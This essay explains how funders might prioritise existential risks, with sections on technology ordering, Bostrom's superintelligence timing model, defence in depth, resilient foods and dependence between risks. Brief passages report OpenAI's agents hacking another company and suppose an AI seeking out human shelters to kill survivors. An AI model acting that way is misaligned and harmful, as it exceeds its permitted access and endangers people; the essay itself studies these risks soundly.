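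### Funding protective technologies before dangerous ones

Humanity can change the order in which technologies arrive without rushing AI. Differential technology development means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up the ones that protect against them. Bostrom introduced the idea in 2002. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, extended it into a general approach for governments, philanthropists and companies, which look across many technologies for opportunities to change their relative timing. They describe three kinds of protective technology:

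- Safety technologies change the dangerous technology itself, like the coded locks that the United States began fitting to nuclear weapons in the 1960s.
- Defensive technologies leave it unchanged but reduce the harm, like encryption that a quantum computer can't break.
- Substitutes provide the same benefit with less risk, like solar power in place of coal.

The order of inventions has mattered before. Sandberg suggests that if people had invented vaccines before making long sea voyages, they could have prevented massive epidemics in the Americas. There was no strong reason the voyages had to come first.

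Nielsen prefers speeding up protection to banning dangerous technology, because none of the bans he reviewed was completely effective. Bans work best when a technology needs large, expensive and visible equipment, or when few people want it. They tend to fail when small groups can develop the technology cheaply in secret. He still thinks partial bans are worth considering, because a ban can be useful even if it doesn't stop the most determined people.

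Funders also have reason to favour protective technologies because these may need only one willing funder, whereas a ban can fail if a single developer ignores it. For example, a foundation could pay for better screening of DNA orders even if every other foundation thought the project unimportant.

### The difficulty of foreseeing effects

The approach works only if people can predict what a technology will do and can influence when it arrives. Sandbrink and colleagues find that both are sometimes possible. The peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024), keeps that conclusion but renames the approach.

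The main objection is that experts often misjudge technologies. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev worked on surfaces that did not reflect radar. Military censors saw no reason to keep his work secret, and American engineers later used it to develop a stealth bomber. Nielsen gives examples where people disagree even about whether a technology raises or lowers risk. A shield against nuclear missiles looks defensive, but a country that felt safe behind one might be more willing to strike first. Bostrom has listed some kinds of geoengineering (deliberately changing the climate) among the technologies people should not develop, while others see geoengineering as protection against climate change.

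A funder can use the ordering rule to work out how confident they need to be about a programme's side effects. In the example with two programmes, programme 1 should go first only if *k* is above one third. The accumulated risk changes in proportion to *k*, so a funder who is unsure of the effect can use its average value. If there is a 70% chance that programme 1 halves risk 2 and a 30% chance that it raises risk 2 by half, the average *k* is 0.2, and programme 2 should go first. To put programme 1 first, the funder would have to be more than 83% sure that it halves risk 2. They would need much less confidence if programme 1 already had the higher score without its side effects.

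Sandberg expects a technology's dangers to be easier to predict when they follow from its defining feature, or when the technology improves in small steps or spreads slowly. Long before anyone built nuclear weapons, physicists could tell they would be more destructive than conventional ones, because nuclear reactions release so much more energy than chemical ones. General-purpose technologies such as AI are much harder to judge. Funding a specific protection, such as a method for keeping AI systems under control, is therefore easier to defend than speeding up AI as a protection against everything else. Nielsen is nevertheless coming to think it plausible that using superintelligence to develop protective technologies will be essential.

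### When to launch superintelligence for the sake of people alive today

Bostrom returned to the question of timing in a 2026 working paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compares developing superintelligence to a risky operation on a patient with severe heart disease, who might die in surgery but will die soon without it. About 170,000 people die every day, and a safe superintelligence might cure most diseases and reverse ageing.

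The paper counts only the interests of people who already exist, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. Suppose these people would live another 40 years on average without superintelligence, and another 1,400 with it because their yearly risk of death would stay at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If *p* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, launching it immediately gives them an average of (1 − *p*) × 1,400 more years, which is more than 40 if *p* is below 97%. If superintelligence would give them only 60 more years instead of 1,400, *p* would have to be below 33%.

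In practice, people could also wait for safety research. In the paper's basic model, each year of waiting removes a fixed share of the remaining AI risk, but people keep dying of other causes. The best moment to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *δ*)

Here *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40, or 2.5%), *m*₁ is the rate afterwards (1/1,400), and *δ* is the rate at which research shrinks the risk, about 0.105 for a fall of 10% a year. With these values, people should launch when the risk has fallen to 18.6%. If it starts at 20%, they should wait about eight months.

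The model then adds three refinements in turn. The first discounts later years of life by 3% a year, the second makes life after superintelligence twice as good, and the third reduces the benefit of each extra year the longer people live.

| Initial risk, and share of it removed each year | Basic model | With discounting | With better lives as well | With diminishing value of extra years as well |
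|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years | launch now | 1.1 years |
| 50%, 1% | launch now | 29.1 years | launch now | 4.4 years |
| 50%, 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 50%, 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years | 3.6 years |
| 80%, 1% | 14.3 years | 75.8 years | 27.1 years | 31.7 years |

If safety research progresses quickly, the best wait is a few years, whatever the other assumptions. If it progresses very slowly, the best wait depends almost entirely on how people value distant years of life. Giving extra weight to the people who are worst off shortens the wait.

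Bostrom concludes that for many of these settings, the best strategy is to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before fully deploying it. This fits Ord's view that research on a specific danger usually achieves more when the danger is close. Bostrom also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

### Objections to launching early

The basic model probably overstates the harm of waiting. In it, everyone has a 2.5% chance of dying each year, but 170,000 deaths a day amount to only about 0.8% of the world's population a year. Using a death rate of about 0.8% to 1% for the first years would lengthen the eight-month wait to roughly ten years.

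Counting future generations makes a larger difference. Bostrom leaves this for later work but says anyone looking for the best date overall would have to consider it. Ordinary deaths don't threaten humanity's survival, so the formula would use the yearly risk of extinction from causes other than AI instead of the death rate. With McAleese's 8% per century, or about 0.08% a year, the best wait in the same example is about 30 years. A funder trying to prevent existential catastrophes therefore can't use the 97% threshold or the short waits as guidance.

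The 30 years could be too long if the present is more dangerous than McAleese believes. *Superintelligence 27*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's 2014 book, reports that Bostrom judged the risk of remaining in a world without superintelligence to be low compared with the risk of creating it. Kenzi Amodei questioned this in the notes by citing the great filter, a hypothesised barrier that keeps advanced civilisations rare. If the filter usually destroys civilisations at about humanity's stage, and it isn't AI, waiting could be very dangerous. But the filter may instead lie in the distant past, for example if life very rarely begins.

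Some people want a long delay because they consider AI much more dangerous. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book Bostrom criticises, regard disaster as almost certain and call for a global ban. If the risk were 99% and research could not lower it, under his basic model it would also be best never to launch. In July 2026, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported a proposal from the AI Futures Project to delay superintelligence until 2040. Its researchers think people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready. If the risk were 75%, as the group estimates, and research removed a tenth of it each year, Bostrom's formula would give a wait of about 13 years, or a launch in 2043 if superintelligence would otherwise be ready in 2030. Much of the disagreement about dates therefore comes from different estimates of the risk, and would remain even if everyone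 counted only people alive today.

Faster safety research is valuable whichever side of that disagreement is right. In the basic model with a 50% initial risk, raising the share of the remaining risk removed each year from 10% to 50% shortens the best wait before launch from 9.4 years to 3.9. It also lowers the risk at launch from about 19% to about 3%.

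## Funding shared causes and general resilience

All the methods so far are ways to choose which catastrophe on a list to work on. If the catastrophes are linked, a funder could instead work on the link, for example by making war between the great powers less likely. Another option is a defence that works against several catastrophes, such as a way to feed people when smoke or dust blocks the sun.

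### Risk factors and security factors

Public health researchers count deaths by disease and by risk factors such as smoking, which causes several fatal diseases. Ord borrows this idea in *The Precipice*. An existential risk factor is anything that raises the total probability of existential catastrophe, whether or not it could end humanity by itself. A security factor is anything that lowers that probability. Great-power war is a risk factor, and a reliable way for countries to settle disputes would be a security factor.

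Ord measures a risk factor by how much total risk would fall if the factor were as low as possible. In the earlier example of a pandemic and a nuclear winter with war as a shared cause, total risk is 25%. Ruling out war would lower it to about 12%, a fall of about 13 percentage points, while eliminating the pandemic would lower it by 15 points and eliminating the nuclear winter by 5. Ruling out war is slightly less valuable than eliminating the pandemic, although war is present in 12 of the 20 points of pandemic risk.

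These three contributions add up to 33 points, which is more than the total risk, because preventing the war and preventing a wartime pandemic save many of the same worlds. A funder who puts factors and catastrophes in one list can't simply divide the budget in proportion to their contributions.

Ord guesses that about a tenth of this century's existential risk would disappear if the great powers were certain not to fight each other. He puts the total risk at 1 in 6, so great-power war would contribute between one and two percentage points. That is more than ten times his estimate for nuclear war.

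Ord has since explained that in his estimates for single risks like nuclear war and supervolcanoes, he assumed a collapse of civilisation was about ten times as likely as direct extinction, but that survivors had a 90% chance of recovering. That made the two routes about equally dangerous, so including collapse roughly doubled his estimates. But he did not include the catastrophes' role as risk factors, such as the effect of being on the brink of nuclear war even if no war breaks out. A government that expects an attack might, for instance, rush an unsafe AI system into use. Ranking risks by Ord's estimates therefore misses this part of the value of preventing nuclear crises.

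### Starting with society's weaknesses

Some researchers think a list of catastrophes is the wrong place to start. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, take a formula from the study of natural disasters:

existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

A hazard is an outside danger, a vulnerability is a weakness in society that lets the hazard do harm, and exposure is the extent to which the hazard reaches what is vulnerable. An earthquake causes a disaster only if people have built in the earthquake zone and their buildings are weak enough to collapse. Liu and his co-authors argue that research on existential risk has concentrated on hazards, although a fairly small shock could bring down a society that is fragile enough.

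They classify vulnerabilities by where they come from. Some are part of being human, like the need for food and air, and laws can do little about them. Others come from inaction, carelessness or deliberate choice. Most of the world depends on a few staple crops, for example, and many computers use chips with the same security flaws. Some countries deliberately keep nuclear missiles ready to launch on a warning that may be false, because they believe this makes their threats more credible.

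Liu and colleagues warn that if funders deal only with hazards, the resulting safety could be merely "symbolic". Humanity might prevent a global pandemic and a nuclear war, then succumb to social conflict or ecological collapse a few decades later.

A second classification, from *Classifying global catastrophic risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2018), shows more directly where one project could help against several risks. It describes each catastrophe by the vital system it damages, how the damage spreads around the world, and why people fail to stop it. The paper applies the first two criteria to eight scenarios. Asteroid impacts, supervolcanic eruptions and nuclear war start very differently, but all three could block sunlight and cause mass starvation. A funder who studied them separately could overlook that producing food without sunlight could help against all three.

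Avin and colleagues caution that a project doesn't deserve priority just because it is relevant to several risks. Its effectiveness and cost also matter, as do the probabilities of the risks. Suppose the chance of a sunlight-blocking disaster this century is 2% from nuclear war, 0.2% from a volcano and 0.01% from an asteroid, and that each would lead to permanent collapse 10% of the time. Alternative foods that halved the chance of collapse to 5% would remove 0.11 percentage points of existential risk, of which 0.10 would come from nuclear war alone. Also helping after an eruption or asteroid impact would add only about a tenth to the project's value.

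In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Cremer and Kemp are more critical of studying hazards separately. They argue that nobody understands society well enough to separate direct risks from risk factors as neatly as Ord does. In their view, researchers should ask how much climate change raises the chance of extinction in a world with particular weaknesses, and by what routes, rather than whether it is an existential risk.

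One of their examples is a scheme to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. The spraying might not look like a global catastrophic risk by itself, but if a war or an eruption stopped it for long enough, the planet would very quickly warm by the amount the spraying had prevented.

Cremer and Kemp also complain that speculative dangers such as AI get priority partly because there are few data to rule them out. This complaint was stronger in 2021 than it is now that OpenAI's agents have hacked another company, although that incident is still very far from extinction. The question they prefer also requires speculation. Estimating how much climate change raises the chance of extinction involves a longer chain of events, most of which have fewer past cases to go on.

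None of these three works gives a rule for dividing money. Cremer and Kemp accept that people should keep studying hazards. Liu and his co-authors acknowledge that their approach adds complexity and that attempts to remove one weakness may create others. Their example is surveillance by advanced AI, which could help stop a group from engineering a pandemic. It could also be a shared cause of other risks, by helping a totalitarian government repress people or by revealing where a rival hides its nuclear weapons, which would make deterrence less stable.

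### Three layers of defence

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), offer a simple model of general protection. A catastrophe must get through three layers to cause extinction. Prevention stops it from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience allows some people to survive and rebuild. The probability of extinction from a given risk is

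*p* = *c* × *g* × *e*

Here *c* is the chance that prevention fails, *g* is the chance that response fails if prevention has failed, and *e* is the chance that resilience fails if both prevention and response have failed.

Halving any of these three numbers halves *p*, so a funder should compare proportional changes instead of percentage points. Suppose *c* is 40%, *g* is 20% and *e* is 2%, which makes *p* 0.16%. A grant that lowers *c* by ten points, to 30%, reduces *p* to 0.12%, while one that lowers *e* by one point, to 1%, reduces *p* to 0.08%.

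The model favours spreading money across the layers only if the budget is fairly large. In this invented example, each further halving within a layer costs twice as much as the one before:

| Layer | First halving | Second halving | Third halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention | $10 million | $20 million | $40 million |
| Response | $30 million | $60 million | $120 million |
| Resilience | $50 million | $100 million | $200 million |

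A funder with $30 million should spend it all on prevention, which cuts the risk to a quarter of its original level. With $60 million, the funder should also pay for the first halving of the risk through response, which cuts it to an eighth. The funder should spend on resilience only once the budget reaches $150 million, which pays for the five cheapest halvings and cuts the risk to 1/32.

Sometimes a layer of defence can do little against a risk. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues note that if a large asteroid hits, nobody can stop the damage from becoming global, so money should go to deflecting asteroids and securing food. The value of resilience also depends on how likely survivors would be to recover without help. Ord expects rebuilding to be easier and faster the second time, but one critic replied that humanity might have to rebuild several times, with less fossil fuel and phosphate left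 after each collapse.

Halving the chance that a disaster gets past a layer of defence reduces extinction risk equally, whichever layer is improved. But better prevention also stops some catastrophes that would kill millions without threatening the species, and a shelter for the last survivors would not help those victims. A funder who also cares about saving lives today therefore has an extra reason to favour prevention.

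### When the layers fail together

Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors do not model interactions between the layers, but they discuss risk factors that could weaken several at once, such as poor global governance. Such a factor can greatly change the result. Suppose there is a 20% chance that governments stop cooperating. Each layer has a 50% chance of failing if they stop and a 5% chance if they don't. Within each case, the layers fail independently.

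| | Chance that each layer fails | Chance that all three fail |
|---|---|---|
| Governments cooperate (80% of worlds) | 5% | 0.0125% |
| Governments don't cooperate (20% of worlds) | 50% | 12.5% |
| All worlds | 14% | 2.51% |

Multiplying the three averages gives 0.27%, about a ninth of the true figure. The formula still works with the right values. Once prevention has failed, governments have probably stopped cooperating, so *g* is 37% instead of 14%, and *e* is 48%.

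Suppose a programme halves response failures, but only when governments cooperate. It removes about 0.2% of the extinction risk, because nearly all the risk lies in cases where governments don't cooperate. The average failure rate of the response layer still falls from 14% to 12%, so an estimate based on that average would wrongly put the reduction in risk at a seventh. A programme that halved response failures only when governments did not cooperate would remove almost half of the risk.

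A funder who fears that the layers will fail together can try to keep governments cooperating or can pay for defences that work without them, such as food stores that towns can run themselves. Another example, from Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors, is keeping a copy of the plan for a power cut somewhere other than on a computer.

Even very robust resilience measures wouldn't protect people from everything. A shelter may help against a pandemic, but an AI trying to kill everyone could look for the shelters. The researcher Nick Beckstead has also argued that new shelters would add little, since isolated peoples, submarine crews and existing shelters already offer some of the same protection.

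### How much of a shared cause a programme must remove

In the earlier four-risk example, catastrophes A and C both strike in 9% of worlds. Suppose a single cause is behind both catastrophes in all of these worlds, and neither would strike there without it. Removing that cause would save all of these worlds, while preventing only A would save none of them because C would still strike.

A programme that removes a share *x* of the cause saves 9*x* percentage points, and a rival project that eliminates B saves 5. The shared-cause programme is better only if *x* is greater than 5/9, or about 56%. An analyst who counted 9 points for A and another 9 for C would put the threshold at 28%, half the correct value.

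It would be extraordinary for a foundation either to remove more than half of a cause like great-power war or to eliminate a catastrophe. The threshold falls if the rival project would do less than eliminate a catastrophe, and rises if the shared-cause programme takes longer than the rival to work. The last column assumes that the programme starts to work 20 years after the rival and that the risk is spread evenly over a century.

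| Share of B that the rival project removes | Share of the cause the programme must remove | The same, with a 20-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 56% | 69% |
| 50% | 28% | 35% |
| 10% | 5.6% | 6.9% |

The figures in the table also hold only if the cause accounts for all 9 points. If it accounts for only 6, the programme must remove 83% of the cause to match a project that eliminates B. If it accounts for less than 5, even removing all of it isn't enough. If the overlap comes only from shared ignorance, there may be no cause for a programme to remove.

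### Are broad causes too crowded and too slow?

A sceptic can accept this arithmetic and still prefer narrow projects, because governments already spend heavily on diplomacy, peacekeeping and other ways of preventing war. Suppose the world spends $50 billion a year on preventing great-power war and $50 million a year on B. A $5 million grant would raise spending on war prevention by 0.01% or spending on B by 10%. If the two problems are equally tractable, the grant would solve 1,000 times as large a share of B as of great-power war. The shared cause is only 1.8 times as large as B, so a grant to B would remove more than 500 times as much risk.

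Broad causes may also take decades to change. If dangerous AI could arrive within five years, a programme that improves relations between countries over a generation may come too late. And if war doesn't break out, a funder can hardly tell whether a grant helped prevent it.

Defenders of broad work can reply that a field's total spending is a poor guide to the value of its best unfunded project. Most spending on peace has other aims, so a specific project, such as a study of how to keep AI from making nuclear crises worse, may be neglected even in a crowded field. But in the example above, such a project would have to achieve over 500 times as much per dollar as the average for its field. This is possible if most of the field's money has little effect on existential risk, but the funder needs evidence about the particular project.

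Broad political action also isn't always slow. Cremer and Kemp point out that the United States tried to use weather modification as a weapon in the Vietnam War, and that a 1976 convention banning such uses seems to have curtailed further research. This is fairly weak evidence that a ban would work as well for AI or nuclear weapons, because governments have much stronger reasons to want them.

Some general defences may be cheap and neglected. Yang and Sandberg (2023), in *Collective Intelligence as Infrastructure for Reducing Broad Global Catastrophic Risks*, propose improving how groups combine what their members know, since almost every response to a catastrophe depends on group decisions. They report that a prediction market, in which people bet on future events, forecast the spread of diseases better than extrapolation from past trends. In experiments on small groups, a single factor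 explained 43% of the variation in performance across many kinds of task, and how members interacted mattered more than their individual skills.

These findings make it plausible that better methods would improve forecasts and committee decisions. They are much weaker evidence that these methods would prevent extinction, because governments in a crisis differ greatly from small groups in a laboratory. The same methods could also help a group build a weapon.

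Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors call it an important open question whether the next dollar does the most good when spent on a specific risk, a cluster of risks or an underlying risk factor.

### Resilient foods compared with AI safety research

*Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2022) estimates how cost-effective resilient foods are compared with AI safety research. Resilient foods are roughly those that people can produce without sunlight, such as mushrooms. They would help after a nuclear winter or another disaster that caused harvests to fail worldwide.

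Comparing the two requires three inputs for each cause: the probability of the catastrophe, how much of humanity's long-term future it would destroy, and how much of that loss a given sum would prevent. Nobody knows these values precisely, so the researchers use a Monte Carlo model, which draws each uncertain input at random from a range, calculates the result, and repeats this many times. One version takes some of its inputs from a survey of researchers who study global catastrophic risks.

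That version gives about 84% confidence that the 100 millionth dollar spent on resilient foods is more cost-effective than AI safety research. The group concludes in its summary that resilient foods should be a top priority for reducing existential risk.

An earlier study by the same four researchers, *Long-term Cost-effectiveness of Interventions for Loss of Electricity/Industry* (2021), finds a 50% to 88% probability that spending about $40 million to prepare for a disaster that disables electricity and industry would be more cost-effective than AI safety research. The result is stronger for money spent now. In one version of the model, four inputs must all be pessimistic before AI safety is more cost-effective, and in another, seven must. Even so, Denkenberger and colleagues say that AI safety is more important overall and should receive more money in total. Both claims can be true because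 the first $40 million spent on a neglected problem can achieve a lot even if the next billion would not.

The researchers' affiliations are a reason for caution. David Denkenberger and Ross Tieman work for the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, a non-profit that develops and promotes resilient foods. A third author, Joshua Pearce, had already written a book with Denkenberger about feeding people after such disasters. Anders Sandberg worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied many existential risks, including AI. The results depend heavily on judgements about unprecedented events, and people who have devoted their careers to one solution may judge it generously, though this doesn't mean the models are wrong.

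Resilient foods could also do less good on average than AI safety, even if we are 84% confident that they do more good per dollar. Suppose there is an 84% chance that a dollar for foods does 3 units of good and a dollar for AI safety does 1, and a 16% chance that foods do 1 unit and AI safety does 100. Foods then average 2.7 units per dollar, compared with 16.8 for AI safety. As with the earlier estimates for AI and nuclear war, a funder should go by the averages, which can depend mostly on a few extreme cases.

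The comparison may have changed in either direction since 2022. Funding for AI safety has grown quickly, which lowers the value of the next dollar if nothing else changes. But a higher estimate of the risk from AI than the model assumed would raise the value of AI safety research and lower that of resilient foods, which are useful in the long run only if humanity also survives AI. If the estimated risk rises from 10% to 50%, and a grant would still remove the same share of it, AI safety research becomes five times as valuable and the value of resilient foods falls by 44%. The value of AI safety research relative to resilient foods is therefore multiplied by nine.

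## Whether the links between risks can be measured, and whether to measure them first

The comparison between resilient foods and AI safety, like most disagreements about what to fund first, depends partly on how often a world that escapes one disaster would succumb to another. A funder can score each risk separately and lose little if the risks are nearly independent, but the resulting ranking could be badly wrong if a few causes lie behind most of them. There are far fewer estimates of the links than of the risks themselves.

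### What separate probabilities can settle

The total risk can't be lower than the largest of the separate probabilities or higher than their sum. If the probability of a pandemic is 20% and that of nuclear winter is 10%, the total lies between 20% and 30%. It is 20% if nuclear winter would happen only in cases where the pandemic would too, and 30% if the two would never happen together. If they are independent, the total is 28%, close to the maximum. Independence usually puts the total near the maximum when risks are small, so negative dependence can raise it only slightly, while positive dependence can lower it a great deal.

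Ord's estimates of existential risk over the next century are the most complete set from one person. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* discusses them, and a database by Aird (2020) lists most of them alongside other people's estimates.

| Cause of existential catastrophe | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| AI that is not aligned with human aims | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
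| Unforeseen risks from human activity | 1 in 30 |
| Other risks from human activity, such as nanotechnology | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Supervolcanoes, asteroids and other natural risks | 1 in 10,000 |
| Total, as Ord states it | 1 in 6 |

The separate estimates allow any total from 10% to 19.0%. If the risks were independent, the total would be 17.85%. Ord's total of 1 in 6, or 16.67%, is 1.2 points lower. Taken literally, this would mean that he expects more overlap than independence would produce.

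Ord expects most pairs of risks to be positively correlated, but readers can't infer this from his table because its figures are rounded and uncertain. If Ord rounded the 6 in "1 in 6" to the nearest whole number, his total could be anything from 15.4% to 18.2%, a range that includes the 17.85% total for independent risks. He rounded the separate estimates too, and an AI risk of 8.7% instead of 10% would bring the independent total down to 1 in 6. He also warns that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low. The independent total would be about 12% with AI risk at 3.3%, and about 36% with AI risk at 30%.

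The same uncertainty affects how much eliminating each risk would help. Eliminating engineered pandemics would save 2.8 points if all the risks were independent, but any saving from 0 to 3.3 points is consistent with the table. For AI, the range is 1 to 10 points.

Even so, the table shows that AI is the risk it would be best to eliminate. Ord's 10% for AI is larger than his other estimates combined, which come to 9.0%. Overlap between AI and pandemics reduces the value of eliminating either one by the same amount, and the remaining risks are too small to make up the difference. AI therefore stays first under any pattern of dependence, though its lead could be as small as 1 percentage point. The order of the other risks could change depending on how they are linked. If nearly all engineered pandemics would strike in worlds that AI would end anyway, eliminating nuclear war could reduce the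 total risk more than eliminating pandemics.

Aird also lists a survey from a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks, and it shows another difficulty. The median participant put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 19%, but the medians for seven causes, including AI, nanotechnology weapons, pandemics and nuclear war, add up to 13.6%. However the seven causes are linked, their combined risk can't be higher than that sum. Either the participants were also worried about other causes, or the medians are inconsistent.

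### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had the same problem, although its 169 participants worked far harder on their answers, typically spending dozens of hours. As Clancy describes it, they first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams of superforecasters or teams of experts. The institute then merged the teams and showed each merged team the other teams' arguments.

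Hadshar, writing with the institute, gives the superforecasters' median forecasts for 2100. The institute asked about the totals in separate questions rather than calculating them from the other answers.

| | More than 10% of people die within five years | Fewer than 5,000 people survive |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% |
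| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% |
| Causes other than human activity | 0.05% | 0.0043% |
| Sum of the five | 7.98% | 0.47% |
| Total if the five were independent | 7.77% | 0.47% |
| Total that forecasters gave | 9.05% | 1% |

Both totals are above the sum, and the extinction total is more than twice the sum. Forecasters may have allowed for causes that aren't on the list. The pathogen figures also come from a post-tournament survey that not everybody answered.

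But medians can produce this result even if every forecaster is consistent. Suppose one forecaster gives AI a 10% chance of ending humanity, another gives pandemics 10%, a third gives nuclear war 10%, and each gives the other two causes zero. The median for every cause is zero, but the median total is 10%. To learn about dependence, an analyst would have to compare each person's total with that person's separate forecasts. Even then, the sum of the separate risks differs from the total expected under independence by only 0.2 percentage points for catastrophes and almost nothing for extinction. Rounding could hide a difference that small, so the comparison could detect only strong positive dependence.

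The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that tournament participants who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for pandemics and nuclear weapons. This correlation between forecasters' estimates doesn't show that the risks themselves are linked, because a pessimist can put every risk at 10% and still believe that they are all independent.

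A correlation between forecasters' estimates of two risks does matter to a funder who can't tell which forecasters to trust. If half of them put AI and pandemics at 10% each, and the other half put them at 1% each, the funder should treat the two risks as positively dependent, even though every forecaster considers them independent. This dependence comes from the shared ignorance described earlier, and it would disappear if the funder learned which group was right.

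So far the results don't show whether superforecasters or experts are more accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares forecasts with outcomes for 38 questions that had an answer by mid-2025, and finds that the two groups did about equally well overall. For dates after 2030 the institute couldn't wait for outcomes, so it rewarded people for predicting what the other participants would say. People who were good at this gave lower estimates of extinction risk. That may mean they have better judgement, or only that they know their fellow superforecasters well.

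People also have trouble stating very small probabilities. A commenter on the institute's announcement pointed out that, in its survey of the public, people who answered in odds gave estimates of extinction about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An institute employee replied that the size of the effect had surprised the team, but that the effect was probably smaller for tournament participants. Joint probabilities are smaller than the probabilities of single catastrophes, so this problem would probably be worse for questions about them.

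### Conditional forecasts

A more direct way to measure a link is to ask how likely one event is if another happens. The survey after the tournament did this for AI. The superforecasters who answered it gave a median probability of 0.225% that AI would cause extinction by 2100. Their median rose to 1% when they assumed that by 2070 there would be artificial general intelligence (AI that can fully substitute for human labour at low cost, or something equally transformative). The experts' median rose from 2% to 6%.

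Part of this rise may come from the wording. The first question was about extinction caused by AI, and the second was about human extinction without naming a cause. In the main tournament, superforecasters had already put extinction from all causes at 1%. Either way, the answers link AI's arrival to AI's own dangers, and nobody asked how its arrival would change the risk of nuclear war or a pandemic.

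The Forecasting Research Institute came closer to that in 2025. Its study *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters about large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. Participants estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, by accident or on purpose, and then revised their estimates under various assumptions about AI.

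| Assumption | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

Under the safeguards, AI companies keep their models private and make them harder to trick into giving forbidden answers, and the law requires companies that sell synthetic DNA to check customers and orders. Experts thought these measures would remove about nine-tenths of the increase.

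In these figures, AI is a shared cause, because it raises the pandemic risk and systems this capable might also be dangerous in themselves. An invented example shows how much that matters for the ranking. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI becomes this capable during the century. If it does, the probability of an AI catastrophe is 20% and that of an existential pandemic is 5%. If it doesn't, AI is harmless and the pandemic risk is 1%. The pandemic risk is therefore five times as high with such AI as without it, the same ratio as in the experts' answers. Suppose also that the two risks are otherwise independent. The overall probability is then 10% for an AI catastrophe and 3% for an existential pandemic.

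Eliminating the pandemic would then save 2.5 points, compared with 2.7 if the risks were independent, so a fivefold effect on the pandemic risk changes the value of eliminating it by only 7%. But safeguards that removed nine-tenths of the increase would save about 1.4 points without reducing the AI risk or the ordinary pandemic risk. In this example the link hardly affects the ranking of the two catastrophes, and it matters mainly because a funder can work on it directly.

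An epidemic that kills 100,000 people is also far from extinction, and the link could be stronger or weaker for the worst pandemics. The experts also said what they would expect if they *learned* that AI had reached a certain level or that governments had required screening. Governments that require screening are probably more careful in other ways too. Some of the fall to 0.4% may therefore come from that other care, and funding screening wouldn't produce that part of the fall.

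### How well forecasters understand the link

Most of these experts thought AI would not match the top virologists before 2030, but the institute and SecureBio then found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025.

Forecasters made the opposite mistake about work in a real laboratory. The non-profit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. It randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and LLMs from mid-2025. In the internet group, 6.6% completed all three tasks, compared with 5.2% in the LLM group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median forecasts among 77 superforecasters and experts had been 12% for the internet group and 27% for the LLM group.

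The result barely changed the forecasters' view of the danger. Of the 65 who answered a second survey, 26 lowered their estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. It would rise to 0.7% if a later trial with newer models found that 25% of the LLM group succeeded and only 5% of the internet group did, and to 1.3% if half of the LLM group succeeded.

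These studies suggest that researchers can measure single steps in a chain, such as whether AI helps novices in a laboratory. They still rely on judgement to estimate how that step affects the risk of an outbreak. Forecasters thought a fivefold gain in skill would only about double the risk, presumably because an attacker also needs a motive, materials and a way to avoid getting caught.

### Why records of past disasters can't show dependence

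Statisticians who study causes of death have shown that records of when each patient died, and of what, can never be enough to make such judgements unnecessary. They call the subject competing risks, because a patient with two fatal diseases dies of whichever kills first. The records can't include when the other disease would have killed them.

*A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks* (Tsiatis, 1975) proved that a model of independent diseases can fit such records perfectly, even if the real diseases are linked. For each disease, the proof takes the rate of deaths at each age among the patients still alive, and constructs an imaginary disease that kills at those rates independently of the others. Together, the imaginary diseases produce exactly the recorded deaths at the recorded ages. A good fit is therefore no evidence that the real diseases are independent.

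The same applies to catastrophes. Suppose astronomers could observe thousands of planets like Earth, and found that catastrophe A had ended 10% of the civilisations, catastrophe B had ended another 10%, and 80% had survived. At least three explanations fit:

| Explanation | A would strike | B would strike | Both would strike | Points saved by eliminating A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B never threaten the same planet | 10% | 10% | 0% | 10 |
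| A and B are independent, with equal and constant hazards | 10.6% | 10.6% | 1.1% | 9.4 |
| Every planet that suffers one would later have suffered the other | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0 |

More planets wouldn't help, because all three explanations predict the same observations.

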